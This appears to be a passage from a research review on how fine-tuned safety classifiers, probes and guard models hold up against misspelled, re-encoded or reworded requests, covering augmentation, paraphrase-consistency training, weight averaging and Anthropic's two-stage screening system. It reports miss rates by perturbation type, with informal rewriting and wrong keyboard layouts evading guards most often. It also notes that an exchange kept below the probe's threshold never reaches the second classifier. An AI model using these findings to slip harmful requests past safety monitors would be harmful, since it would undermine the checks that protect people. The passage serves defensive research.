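Probes can also show whether fine-tuning erases a model's internal representation of harm. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, such as everyday instructions and maths problems, to make 138 models. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

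The researchers compared two kinds of probe. A frozen probe keeps its weights from the original chat model, which tests whether the old direction still separates harmful from harmless requests. A refitted probe is trained on the new model's activations, which tests whether any direction still separates them. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained, for models whose refusals weakened and for those whose refusals did not.

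| Probe | End of the request, weakened / not | Just before the reply, weakened / not |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 103% / 101% | 38% / 87% |
| Refitted | 103% / 102% | 67% / 95% |
| Frozen, requests from other sources | 84% / 94% | 46% / 89% |

At the end of the request, even the frozen probe worked as well as before on familiar sources, including in a model that obeyed 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, refitting the probe recovered the part of the loss caused by a change of direction, but a new linear probe could not recover the rest. In the models with weakened refusals, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

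These results suggest that a fine-tuned model can behave badly without losing the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But Cao and colleagues did not train the models as safety classifiers or test them on misspelled requests. The lower figures for other sources also suggest that the near-perfect results depended partly on familiar data.

Developers can freeze either a base model or its chat version, and probes trained on the chat version did better in two studies that compared matched models. In Tsatsos's study, their ROC-AUC on XSTest was 0.016 to 0.052 higher than that of probes trained on the base models. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a similar advantage of 0.026 to 0.043. Sahoo and colleagues report that instruction tuning makes toxic and safe text about 20% harder to separate, but their chat model was also larger, with 4 billion weights compared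 with the base model's 0.6 billion.

### A probe in a deployed system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system from the AI company Anthropic that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological and other weapons. Its first stage is a probe that uses activations from every layer of the chatbot and updates its score as the chatbot writes. In training, the probe averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. In the tests by David and colleagues, averaging over the last 16 tokens also helped against typing errors near the end of a prompt.

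Anthropic first tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards. About 1.4% of the attempts got past the probe when it was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. At the same refusal rate, it did better than a classifier fine-tuned from a small internal model and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The three classifiers have different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Anthropic had also fine-tuned a classifier from Sonnet 4 to label the probe's training data, but left it out of this comparison.

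Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of the two fine-tuned classifiers, so each could catch some of the other's errors.

In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system computes

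final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of running an earlier fine-tuned classifier on all traffic. People trying to defeat the system found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours of testing.

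The second stage lets Anthropic set a low threshold for the probe, because a false alarm usually only triggers another check. But if a perturbation keeps an unsafe exchange below that threshold, the fine-tuned classifier never receives the exchange and can't correct the miss.

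## Which perturbed training examples help, and does the gain reach perturbations not trained on?

Augmentation, which adds perturbed copies of training examples, usually makes a classifier better at handling the same kinds of perturbation. The gain can extend to similar perturbations but often doesn't reach very different ones. Augmentation can also backfire if developers perturb mostly unsafe examples, because the classifier learns to treat odd spelling as a sign that text is unsafe.

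### How to augment a training set

Developers first choose which perturbations to train on, ideally after looking at the errors people make. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) examined about 40 real German spelling errors. About a third reflected how the words sound, and another third were missing letters. Their artificial training errors included neither kind, only scrambled letters and letters replaced with a neighbour on the keyboard.

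Oblakov and colleagues perturbed both safe and unsafe examples to train HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a guard model for Russian and English that they fine-tuned from Qwen3-0.6B with LoRA. Of its 464,092 training examples, 52,493 (11.3%) were augmented. Eight changes of surface form produced 38,729 of these, and the other 13,764 were simulated attacks and harmless counterparts. The researchers perturbed chatbots' replies as well as users' requests. In one development round, a model trained without the perturbed replies did worse on seven of eight kinds of perturbed harmless text and caught no more of the perturbed harmful text.

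Each perturbed copy normally keeps the original's label, so developers need to check that the label still fits. For example, a paraphrasing prompt in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) instructs a language model to preserve the meaning, but also to replace some words with offensive ones that sound the same and mean something else. A harmless example could become offensive this way and still be labeled "safe".

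*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of Anthropic's system for screening conversations about weapons. The researchers used a language model to write new attacks on a chatbot, but the chatbot's replies often didn't answer the original harmful question. Training on such attacks made the classifiers worse, so the researchers kept an attack only if its reply overlapped enough with a real answer to the question.

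Developers also have to decide how much of the data to perturb, with little evidence to guide them. David and colleagues gave every training example at least one typing error when they augmented their probe, while surface changes made up 8% of the examples for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Neither study varied the share while keeping everything else the same. Keeping some clean text seems wise. When Belinkov and Bisk trained a German translation model only on text full of real misspellings, its score on clean text fell from 34.8 to 25.8 BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

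Developers should reserve some kinds of perturbation for testing, because otherwise a good result may mean only that the model was trained on similar ones. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), a study of image inspection, describes two versions of a classifier, one trained with every augmentation and one trained without those that resemble the test perturbations. The first did better on clean images, but the paper bases its conclusions about robustness on the second.

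### When odd spelling becomes a sign of harm

Suppose half of a training set is unsafe, and developers perturb 10% of the unsafe examples but only 1% of the safe ones. Ten of every eleven perturbed examples are then unsafe. A classifier can reduce its training loss by treating odd spelling as evidence of harm, even if it can decode the text perfectly.

We can work out how much weight this evidence gets. If developers choose at random which examples of each label to perturb, the best prediction for a perturbed text is

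odds of unsafe = odds from the content × (share of unsafe examples perturbed ÷ share of safe examples perturbed)

Here the last factor is 10. Suppose a classifier would give a harmless message a 10% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1 to 9. A typo raises the odds to 10 to 9, a chance of 53%, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags the message. If developers perturb both groups at the same rate, the factor is 1 and odd spelling carries no information about the label.

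This may be what happened to IBM's Granite Guardian models, which flagged nearly all safe prompts that contained look-alike characters.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data largely avoids the problem for requests. The ratio of unsafe to safe requests is 0.72 overall and about 0.81 among augmented requests, only 1.1 times as high. For replies, the ratio is 0.70 overall and 1.68 among augmented replies, 2.4 times as high. Oblakov and colleagues perturbed only requests in their tests, so we don't know whether the model is too quick to flag replies with odd spelling.

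Perturbing safe requests still raised the false alarm rate. The model flagged 5.3% of these requests in their clean form, 13.9% across all eight changes, and 26.2% in the wrong keyboard layout, which was the worst case. It flagged only 1.6% of all clean safe requests, but using that figure as the baseline would exaggerate the effect, because the requests chosen for perturbation were harder than average. With balanced labels, odd text does not predict an unsafe label in training, but the model can still misclassify a request it can't decipher.

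Changing the mix of labels shifted those guesses. An earlier version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed only 6.1% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout but flagged 35.8% of safe ones. Oblakov and colleagues then rebalanced the augmented examples so that each kind of perturbation had a more typical share of harmful text. Misses rose to 12.5% and false alarms fell to 26.2%. Balanced accuracy improved only from about 79% to 81%, so the rebalancing mostly replaced false alarms with misses.

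Six later rounds of added data showed the same trade-off. One cut false alarms on text typed in the wrong keyboard layout from 26.2% to 22.2% but raised misses on perturbed harmful requests from 9.7% to 11.6%, and Oblakov and colleagues did not adopt it. All these experiments used a model with 0.6 billion weights, so they can't show whether a larger model could reduce both errors at once.

Harmless training examples can also help a classifier catch harmful text. Sharma and colleagues trained with and without machine-written harmless conversations, keeping a fixed pool of other harmless text in both cases, and found that including the conversations improved robustness by over 40%. Operators usually set a classifier's threshold to meet a limit on false alarms, so a classifier that gives harmless text lower scores can use a lower threshold and catch more attacks. The experiment varied the topics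 of the harmless text rather than its spelling, but the same reasoning applies to typos.

Operators sometimes want a classifier to flag text because it is strange. Anthropic's policy for these classifiers is to flag any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher, whatever the hidden message, and any text that is completely unintelligible. That makes sense for a system guarding against chemical weapons, where occasionally flagging a harmless puzzle is acceptable. The same rule would work poorly for ordinary typing errors, which are common in harmless messages.

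### Gains on the changes used in training

In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) tested a toxicity detection model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of a fixed vocabulary of tokens. They replaced letters in online comments with similar-looking characters or removed some vowels. All the models they tested got worse as they altered more characters, but the byte-level model's performance fell the least.

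Lees and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on comments in which they had altered about 30% of the letters. The byte-level model's ROC-AUC returned to 0.860, the level it had reached on clean comments. mT5-small, which uses ordinary tokens, recovered to 0.845, which was 0.021 below its score on clean comments. They credit the byte-level design, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation because only the byte-level model had been pretrained on billions of online comments.

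The recovery may have had two causes. Before this step, neither model had trained on Civil Comments, the dataset used in the test, so fine-tuning on altered Civil Comments taught them the dataset's topics and how its comments are labelled, as well as the altered spelling. Fine-tuning a control model on unaltered Civil Comments would have separated these effects.

David and colleagues ran a cleaner test with their probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Typing errors near the end of a prompt had lowered the probe's detection rate by 12 points. After training on prompts with such errors, the probe caught 93.8% of the perturbed unsafe prompts, up from 85.4%, and 97.5% of the clean ones. Augmentation thus recovered about 70% of the loss without lowering detection on clean prompts, though moving the probe had worked better. The test used the same kinds of errors as the training, so it provides no evidence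 of transfer to other kinds.

*AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model with eight billion weights from the software company ServiceNow. The model's training data includes typing errors, digits in place of letters, paraphrases and changes in word order. But the researchers did not train a version without this augmentation or test the model on perturbed text, so the results don't show whether the augmentation helped.

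AprielGuard's data also shows why an overall balance of labels isn't enough. About 40% of its roughly 328,000 examples are unsafe, but 86% of the standalone prompts that try to manipulate the chatbot are unsafe. Kasundra and colleagues don't report how the typing errors were distributed. If the errors were mostly in manipulative prompts, a typo would be a strong sign of an unsafe label.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* tests augmentation on a model with 300 million weights and reports that augmentation alone had little effect on ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts. That test measures whether artificial variations help with everyday text in general, so the augmentation might still have helped with particular typos or paraphrases.

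The table compares HiveTraceGuard-Pro with Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guard model of the same size, on Russian requests. The requests come from a test set that Oblakov and colleagues wrote themselves and consulted while developing their model.

| Model | Misses, clean / perturbed | False alarms, clean / perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6B | 5% / 13% | 2% / 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 0.6B | 14% / 21% | 7% / 12% |
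| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 8% / 15% | 3% / 5% |

On perturbed requests, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's miss rate was 8 points lower than the small Qwen3Guard's, with about the same false alarm rate. But it was already 9 points ahead on clean requests. Perturbation raised its miss rate by about as much as the others' and its false alarm rate by more. The lead could come from any difference in training data, such as the larger share of Russian text, and does not show that augmentation narrowed the performance gap between clean and perturbed text.

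### Does training on one kind of error help with another?

Machine translation provides the clearest early evidence. Belinkov and Bisk trained translation models on German text with different kinds of error and tested each model on every kind. Their training and test texts contained errors in as many words as possible, so the test was severe. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Errors in training | Clean text | Scrambled letters | Keyboard slips | Real misspellings |
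|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled letters | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard slips | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Real misspellings | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Scrambled letters and keyboard slips | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| All three | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Each translation model did well on the errors it had trained on and badly on the rest. Training on scrambled letters made text with keyboard slips slightly harder to translate. Training on a mix of errors worked, but mainly for the kinds included. Training on both scrambled letters and keyboard slips raised the score on real misspellings by less than 2 points.

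The gain did transfer between closely related errors, but only in one direction. A model trained on fully scrambled words scored 33.4 on words with two neighbouring letters swapped, while a model trained on swapped letters scored only 2.2 on fully scrambled words. Training on the harder version of a change therefore seems better than training on the easier one.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, found that training on artificial errors made translation models more robust to real misspellings. They left about 60% of words clean and gave each of the others one of four random errors: a deleted letter, an inserted letter, a replaced letter or two swapped letters. They generated new errors on every pass through the data and used real misspellings only for testing.

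On German test text with as many real misspellings as possible, the model trained on clean text scored 12.5 and the one trained on the artificial errors scored 23.3. Training on the artificial errors recovered half of the points lost to misspelling in German, about 28% in French and about 21% in Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point in all three languages.

Training on text with deleted letters made the most difference. Without deletions, the German score fell from 23.3 back to 15.0, while removing swaps lowered it only to 23.1. Belinkov and Bisk had used no deletions or insertions, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Karpukhin and colleagues also used a different network, kept more clean text and didn't rerun the earlier training mixture, so the choice of errors may not explain all of it. They suggest that deletions and insertions help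 because they change the distances between letters, so the model can't depend on fixed letter positions.

The benefit was much smaller at everyday error rates. With about 2% of words misspelled, training on artificial errors raised the German score by 0.2 points, compared with 3.4 points when about 10% were misspelled. The training also made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where the score rose by 0.5 points in one direction between English and French and fell by 0.5 in the other. Such posts differ from formal text mostly in their slang, new words and grammar, which random spelling errors don't reproduce.

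### Trained and untrained changes in a safety classifier

Oblakov and colleagues tested HiveTraceGuard-Pro on five of the eight perturbations it was trained on and on three they had kept out of training. Each row below covers about 345 harmful and 450 safe requests.

| Change to the request | Training examples | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Random capitals | 6,163 | 13.6% | 19.3% |
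| Inserted symbols | 6,474 | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Characters replaced by symbols | 6,299 | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Russian in Latin letters | 3,566 | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 3,548 | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| All lower case | 0 | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | 0 | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Informal rewriting | 0 | 30.7% | 10.7% |

On average, the model missed 11.3% of harmful requests with changes used in training and 14.1% with other changes. False alarms averaged 15.9% and 10.4%, respectively. These averages don't show how well augmentation transferred, because the changes aren't equally difficult. Lowercasing hardly alters text, and a model may handle it well without augmentation. Training on random capitals may have helped with text entirely in capitals, but confirming this would require a version trained without random capitals.

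Informal rewriting is the exception, with a miss rate more than twice that of any other change. It changes the words themselves as well as their form, and training on symbols and keyboard errors apparently did not prepare the model for that. Some rewritten requests may also have lost part of their harmful meaning, so a few of the misses may be reasonable. Developers who want robustness to rewording probably need to include reworded examples or train for consistent labels across paraphrases.

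Oblakov and colleagues tested transfer more directly in an experiment with an earlier version. When they removed the wrong-keyboard examples from training, misses on that change rose from 35.7% to 62.6%, so the other kinds of augmentation evidently couldn't replace them.

Even a small mismatch between training and testing may matter. At one stage, the programs that generated the wrong-keyboard examples for training and testing treated a few letters differently, and the model missed 67.5% of the harmful wrong-keyboard requests in the test. After Oblakov and colleagues aligned the two programs and rebalanced the data, it missed 12.5%. Other parts of the training changed too, so the mismatch may explain only some of the improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model trained on one version of a perturbation will handle every other version.

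Sharma and colleagues found more encouraging results with larger models and a wider range of perturbations. They fine-tuned classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku on text altered by translation, paraphrasing, different system prompts and several jailbreak methods, alone and in combination. They tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods and perturbations not included in the augmentation. The chatbot refused 14% of these attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. Refusals in ordinary conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

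That comparison measures the whole system, including the benefit of having any classifier at all. A separate ablation varied only the number of augmentation types, using a quarter of the usual training data. Adding more types generally increased the share of attacks caught at a fixed false alarm rate. This is good evidence for varied augmentation, but the attacks were mostly jailbreaks, and a classifier could get better at catching those without getting better at handling typos.

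### Restoring an ability or teaching a new one

When augmentation improves a classifier, it may be preserving an ability of the base model that fine-tuning would otherwise have damaged, or adding one the base model lacked. The worked example of feature distortion can show the difference. It scored a text as v(b1·x1 + b2·x2), where each b measures how strongly the base model responds to harm in one spelling, and v is a new head that starts at zero.

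Suppose the training data now contains k different spellings, including the normal one, and every b starts at 1. Training ends when every trained spelling gets the correct score of 1, so each trained b equals 1/v. As before, v² minus the sum of the trained b² keeps its starting value, which is −k. This gives

v² − k/v² = −k

An untrained spelling keeps its original b, so its score is v times b. The table compares an untrained spelling the base model already handles (b = 1) with one it barely recognises (b = 0.2).

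| Spellings in training | v | Untrained spelling, b = 1 | Untrained spelling, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal only) | 0.786 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.856 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.924 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.953 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Training on more varied spellings brings the familiar spelling close to the correct score, even though no training example contains it. With more spellings to fit, the head does more of the learning and the features need to change less. But no amount of variety helps much with the unfamiliar spelling. Training directly on either spelling would give it a score of 1, so we can't tell from success on a trained change whether augmentation restored an ability or taught a new one. Transfer to an untrained change suggests that the base model could already handle it. Real networks share features between spellings, so a new skill may transfer more widely than it does here.

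Two comparisons are consistent with the earlier prediction that classifiers that generate their verdict suffer less from feature distortion. Oblakov and colleagues trained a classification head on the same augmented data, and it scored 82.2% macro-F1 on a mixture of clean and perturbed requests, compared with 89.8% for the generated verdict. Sharma and colleagues also found that generated verdicts worked better than a new head. However, neither study reports how much each method's performance dropped from clean to perturbed text, so the heads may have been worse on both kinds of text.

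The translation models in Belinkov and Bisk and in Karpukhin et al. had no general pretraining, so augmentation must have taught them a new skill. Llama, by contrast, could already interpret nearly all the misspelled prompts, so augmentation only taught the probe to make better use of what Llama encoded.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro seems to have learned to handle the wrong keyboard layout during fine-tuning rather than inherited that ability from its base model, which missed most harmful requests when prompted. Oblakov and colleagues also considered using labels from a model with 32 billion weights, but it flagged 82.7% of safe requests in the wrong layout, compared with 25.3% for their own small model. If even the larger model couldn't interpret these requests, the small base model probably had little ability for fine-tuning to discard. Probing Qwen3-0.6B before fine-tuning would test this better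 than prompting it.

None of these studies tested all three models needed to show that augmentation restores a lost ability: the base model, a classifier fine-tuned only on clean examples, and one fine-tuned with augmentation. On the same perturbed text, the base model and the augmented classifier would both have to do well, and the clean-trained classifier would have to do worse.

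## Can a different training objective or weight averaging preserve robustness?

A different training objective can make a safety classifier more consistent across paraphrases, and averaging a tuned model's weights with the original's has worked very well for images. But no published study appears to show that either method preserves the robustness of a safety classifier's base model. The most relevant study compares guard models only with their earlier versions, and most of the other evidence comes from photographs, film reviews and summaries.

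### Training a classifier to score paraphrases alike

Adding perturbed examples to the training data teaches a classifier the right label for each altered text. Pinneri and Louizos instead took six already trained guard models and trained them further to give every paraphrase of a chatbot's reply the same score, whatever that score was, so this training needed no labels. A small language model reworded the replies and filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. They updated the guard models with LoRA, using a rank of only 1 or 2.

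The guard model's score p runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). For n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ and a shared target t, the loss is the average distance from the target:

(1/n) × (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|)

The result depends heavily on the target. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.52, which counts as safe even though three of the five scores count as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos use a skew-aware target instead. They convert the scores to log odds and check whether the middle half is lopsided. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, as here, the target is the 25th percentile, or 0.30. If a few score much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. With a target of 0.30, the loss in this example is 0.28.

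Training towards the mean raised scores so much that some models no longer rated any reply confidently unsafe. This is probably because averaging raised many unsafe scores and lowered few safe ones. Before training, 59% to 80% of the replies that the guard models scored unsafe had at least one paraphrase that scored safe, while only about 0.5% to 4% of the replies they scored safe had a paraphrase that scored unsafe. The training program also recalculates the target from the model's current scores, so the shift can build up.

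The skew-aware target reduces this drift, but the loss doesn't use the correct label. A guard model that gave every text a score of 0.9 would have a loss of zero. If the model scores most paraphrases of a harmful reply as safe, training toward the target raises the few correct low scores to match the incorrect high ones.

The table gives the results with the skew-aware target. Accuracy comes from BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies with human safety labels.

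| Guard model | Average flip rate, before / after | Accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.53% / 24.66% | 72.49% / 74.54% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.91% / 18.18% | 68.72% / 72.03% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.87% / 9.14% | 80.77% / 82.89% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.36% / 15.21% | 79.94% / 79.81% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.82% / 15.65% | 47.73% / 49.06% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 34.99% / 6.54% | 47.96% / 49.12% |

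Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points in five models and barely changed in the sixth, so the models did not become more consistent by becoming less accurate. But consistency is of little use in ShieldGemma 2B, which still labelled only about half of the replies correctly, even though its flip rate fell the most in relative terms.

The flip rates are also less impressive than they look, because each is an unweighted average of three groups: replies that the model scored below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and above 0.75. A small group counts as much as a large one, and replies can move between groups. Dividing every score's log odds by a constant moves scores towards 0.5 but changes no label. When Pinneri and Louizos did this, ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate fell from 29.82% to 1.07%, although exactly the same replies flipped.

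Splitting the replies at 0.5 avoids that problem. By this measure, the consistency training lowered the flip rate of replies scored unsafe in all six models but raised the flip rate of replies scored safe in five of them. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the first rate fell from 59.1% to 50.0% and the second rose from 0.5% to 1.6%. Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many replies scored unsafe, but if fewer than about a tenth did, both before and after training, the total number of flips for Llama Guard 3 8B went up.

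They also tested the models on four styles not used in training: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. They conclude that the gains generalise. Flip rates fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, including all six for confidently unsafe replies, but rose in three models for confidently safe replies.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe, before / after | Confidently safe, before / after |
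|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.33% / 37.04% | 6.47% / 10.04% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.85% / 27.27% | 13.26% / 17.04% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.00% / 16.67% | 18.90% / 26.85% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.27% / 16.67% | 49.44% / 30.29% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.31% / 18.18% | 9.69% / 3.97% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.55% / 25.00% | 11.52% / 10.18% |

A flip in the confidently safe group means the guard model flagged a paraphrase of a reply it had accepted. The flag is a false alarm if the reply is harmless, but it could also be correct. The gain transferred to new styles for ShieldGemma and the small Granite Guardian, but only partly for the other three models.

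Across all the paraphrase filter's "yes" answers, precision was 64%. It was above 90% only for answers the filter gave with a probability of at least 98%. If the filter accepts pairs that differ in meaning, training a guard model on them could teach the model to ignore differences that matter.

Pinneri and Louizos use "base" and "pretrained" to mean the guard model as its developer released it. They did not test the Llama, Granite or Gemma models the guards were built from, so the training may have restored an ability those models had or taught a new one.

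### Averaging the original and tuned weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to undo much of the damage from fine-tuning in image models. They mostly used CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without fine-tuning by picking the caption that fits best. After fine-tuning it on ImageNet photographs, they averaged each weight with its original value:

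θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

θ₀ is the original weights, θ₁ is the tuned weights, and α is the tuned model's share of the average. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and on five related tests with unfamiliar images, such as sketches and sculptures.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Head only | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Head only, averaged (α = 0.5) | 83.7% | 75.9% |
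| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, averaged (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar images by about 5 percentage points. Weight averaging more than reversed that loss and slightly raised accuracy on ImageNet. Averaging produces a single model, so it takes no more compute to run.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a useless model. Averaging a fine-tuned model with its original can work because accuracy seems to stay high all along the straight line between their weights. The original and fine-tuned models also make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the head, the original model was more confident on unfamiliar images and the fine-tuned one was more confident on ImageNet, so the averaged model tended to follow whichever was more accurate.

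Averaging also made the choice of learning rate less important. Without averaging, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies that differed by less than 0.3 points, but their accuracies on unfamiliar images differed by as much as 8 points. A developer looking only at ImageNet could not have known which to choose. Penalising distance from the original weights during training did not work as well as averaging.

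Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classification. For the method to work on a safety classifier, the developer needs the exact parent model, or at least one with matching internal units. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that align the units of models with different starting points, but a classifier and its parent don't need this step.

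Weight averaging also requires both models to produce their verdicts in the same way. If the classifier generates its verdict as text, the base model can use the same prompt and the same two label words, but a new classification head has no counterpart in the base model. In the worked example with two spellings, the head starts at 0, so averaging all the weights equally with the starting model lowers the score of harmful text from 1 to 0.45 in normal spelling and from 0.79 to 0.39 in altered spelling. With a threshold of 0.5, the averaged classifier misses harmful text in both spellings. A developer could avoid this by first training the head on the frozen base model, then fine-tuning all the weights, and averaging the weights from before and after that fine-tuning.

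Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights can help even when the original model is poor at the task. On satellite and wildlife pictures, CLIP was less than 30% accurate before fine-tuning, yet averaging improved the tuned model's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures by 3.5 and 6.2 points, respectively. A base model that classifies poorly when prompted might therefore still be worth averaging with its fine-tuned version.

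For a LoRA classifier, the calculation is especially simple. If the base matrix is W and the update is s·BA, then

(1 − α)·W + α·(W + s·BA) = W + α·s·BA

so averaging with the base model just shrinks the adapter. A developer could try several values of α without any retraining. They would need misspelled or reworded prompts to choose between them, and would have to reset the threshold for each value.

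No published study appears to have tried this on a safety classifier and tested the result on perturbed text. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) merges guardrail classifiers fine-tuned for different policies, which is a different use of averaging. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) mixes safety-trained models with their base models, using a weight of 0.2 or 0.3, to balance robustness against general ability, but these are chat models rather than classifiers.

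### Keeping the tuned model close to the pretrained one

Other methods intervene during training to limit what the model loses. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, studied adversarial fine-tuning, which searches for synonyms that change a model's prediction and trains the model on the altered text. They found that this moved the weights further and further from their pretrained values, and that putting more emphasis on robustness increased the distance.

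RIFT, a fine-tuning method, preserves the pretrained model's features rather than its weights. It runs the pretrained model alongside the model being fine-tuned. The fine-tuned model's features for an altered text must identify the pretrained model's features for the clean version among those of other texts with the same label. The table gives accuracy on film reviews under one synonym attack.

| Training method | BERT | RoBERTa |
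|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 74.8% | 70.3% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the pretrained weights | 73.9% | 69.3% |
| The same, randomly resetting weights to pretrained values | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, with RIFT | 77.2% | 73.5% |

Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values hardly helped, while preserving the pretrained features added 2 to 3 points. This is consistent with the idea that pretraining produces useful features that fine-tuning can damage. But most of the improvement came from training on altered text, which added 37 points for BERT and 28 for RoBERTa. Dong and colleagues did not measure the robustness of a classifier built on the frozen pretrained model, so we don't know how much robustness there was to preserve.

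*ROSE* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) selects which weights to update at each training step. One version runs the same text through the network twice, each time with a different random part switched off, and freezes the weights that most affect the difference between the two outputs. Another version freezes weights whose latest update would differ sharply from the average of their recent updates. The researchers combined the two and tested RoBERTa on four language tasks, using ordinary examples and examples that others had altered to fool models.

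| Model and training | Ordinary examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary fine-tuning | 89.2% | 24.8% |
| RoBERTa-base, ROSE | 88.9% | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, ordinary fine-tuning | 92.2% | 55.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, ROSE | 91.9% | 64.3% |

ROSE clearly helped, and it needed no altered training examples. But even with ROSE, the smaller model did worse on the altered examples than random guessing between each task's two possible answers. Switching to the larger model helped more than ROSE did. Updating fewer weights was not enough on its own, since another method that freezes some weights did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the altered examples.

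A more recent method uses LoRA. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, compare a model's outputs for clean and perturbed versions of a document, segment by segment, and penalise the segments whose meaning changes most. They also penalise large adapters. Their reasoning is that if a perturbation changes a layer's input by ε, the layer's output changes by

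W·ε + s·BA·ε

and only the second term comes from fine-tuning. A small adapter can't amplify the perturbation much. It can't do much to correct it either, so this penalty should help most when the base model already handles the perturbation well.

Li and colleagues tested the method on summarizing documents altered with typos, synonyms or paraphrases, with mixed results. On one set of news articles, a standard quality score fell by less than with SMART, an established method for making outputs consistent, but the summaries' meaning changed slightly more. On another set of news articles, both differences were reversed. Li and colleagues did not compare the method with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning or with the base model. A classifier that outputs one word has no segments to compare, so only the penalty on adapter size would apply to it.

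Hossain and colleagues tested this kind of method on guard models to prevent the damage they had seen after further training on everyday instructions. They used 80 harmful and harmless prompts, many of them repeated, to find the directions in which each guard model's activations varied most within and between the two groups. They then penalised movement along those directions and strengthened the penalty when it conflicted with the new task.

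Granite Guardian refused 75% of harmful prompts after the extra training with this penalty, and 0% without it. But the test again used only 20 clean prompts and counted refusals rather than correct labels, and the penalty may only have prevented a numerical fault. The method also keeps the model close to the finished guard, so it can't restore anything the guard had already lost. A developer could instead use the base model as the reference when first training the guard, but Hossain and colleagues did not try this.

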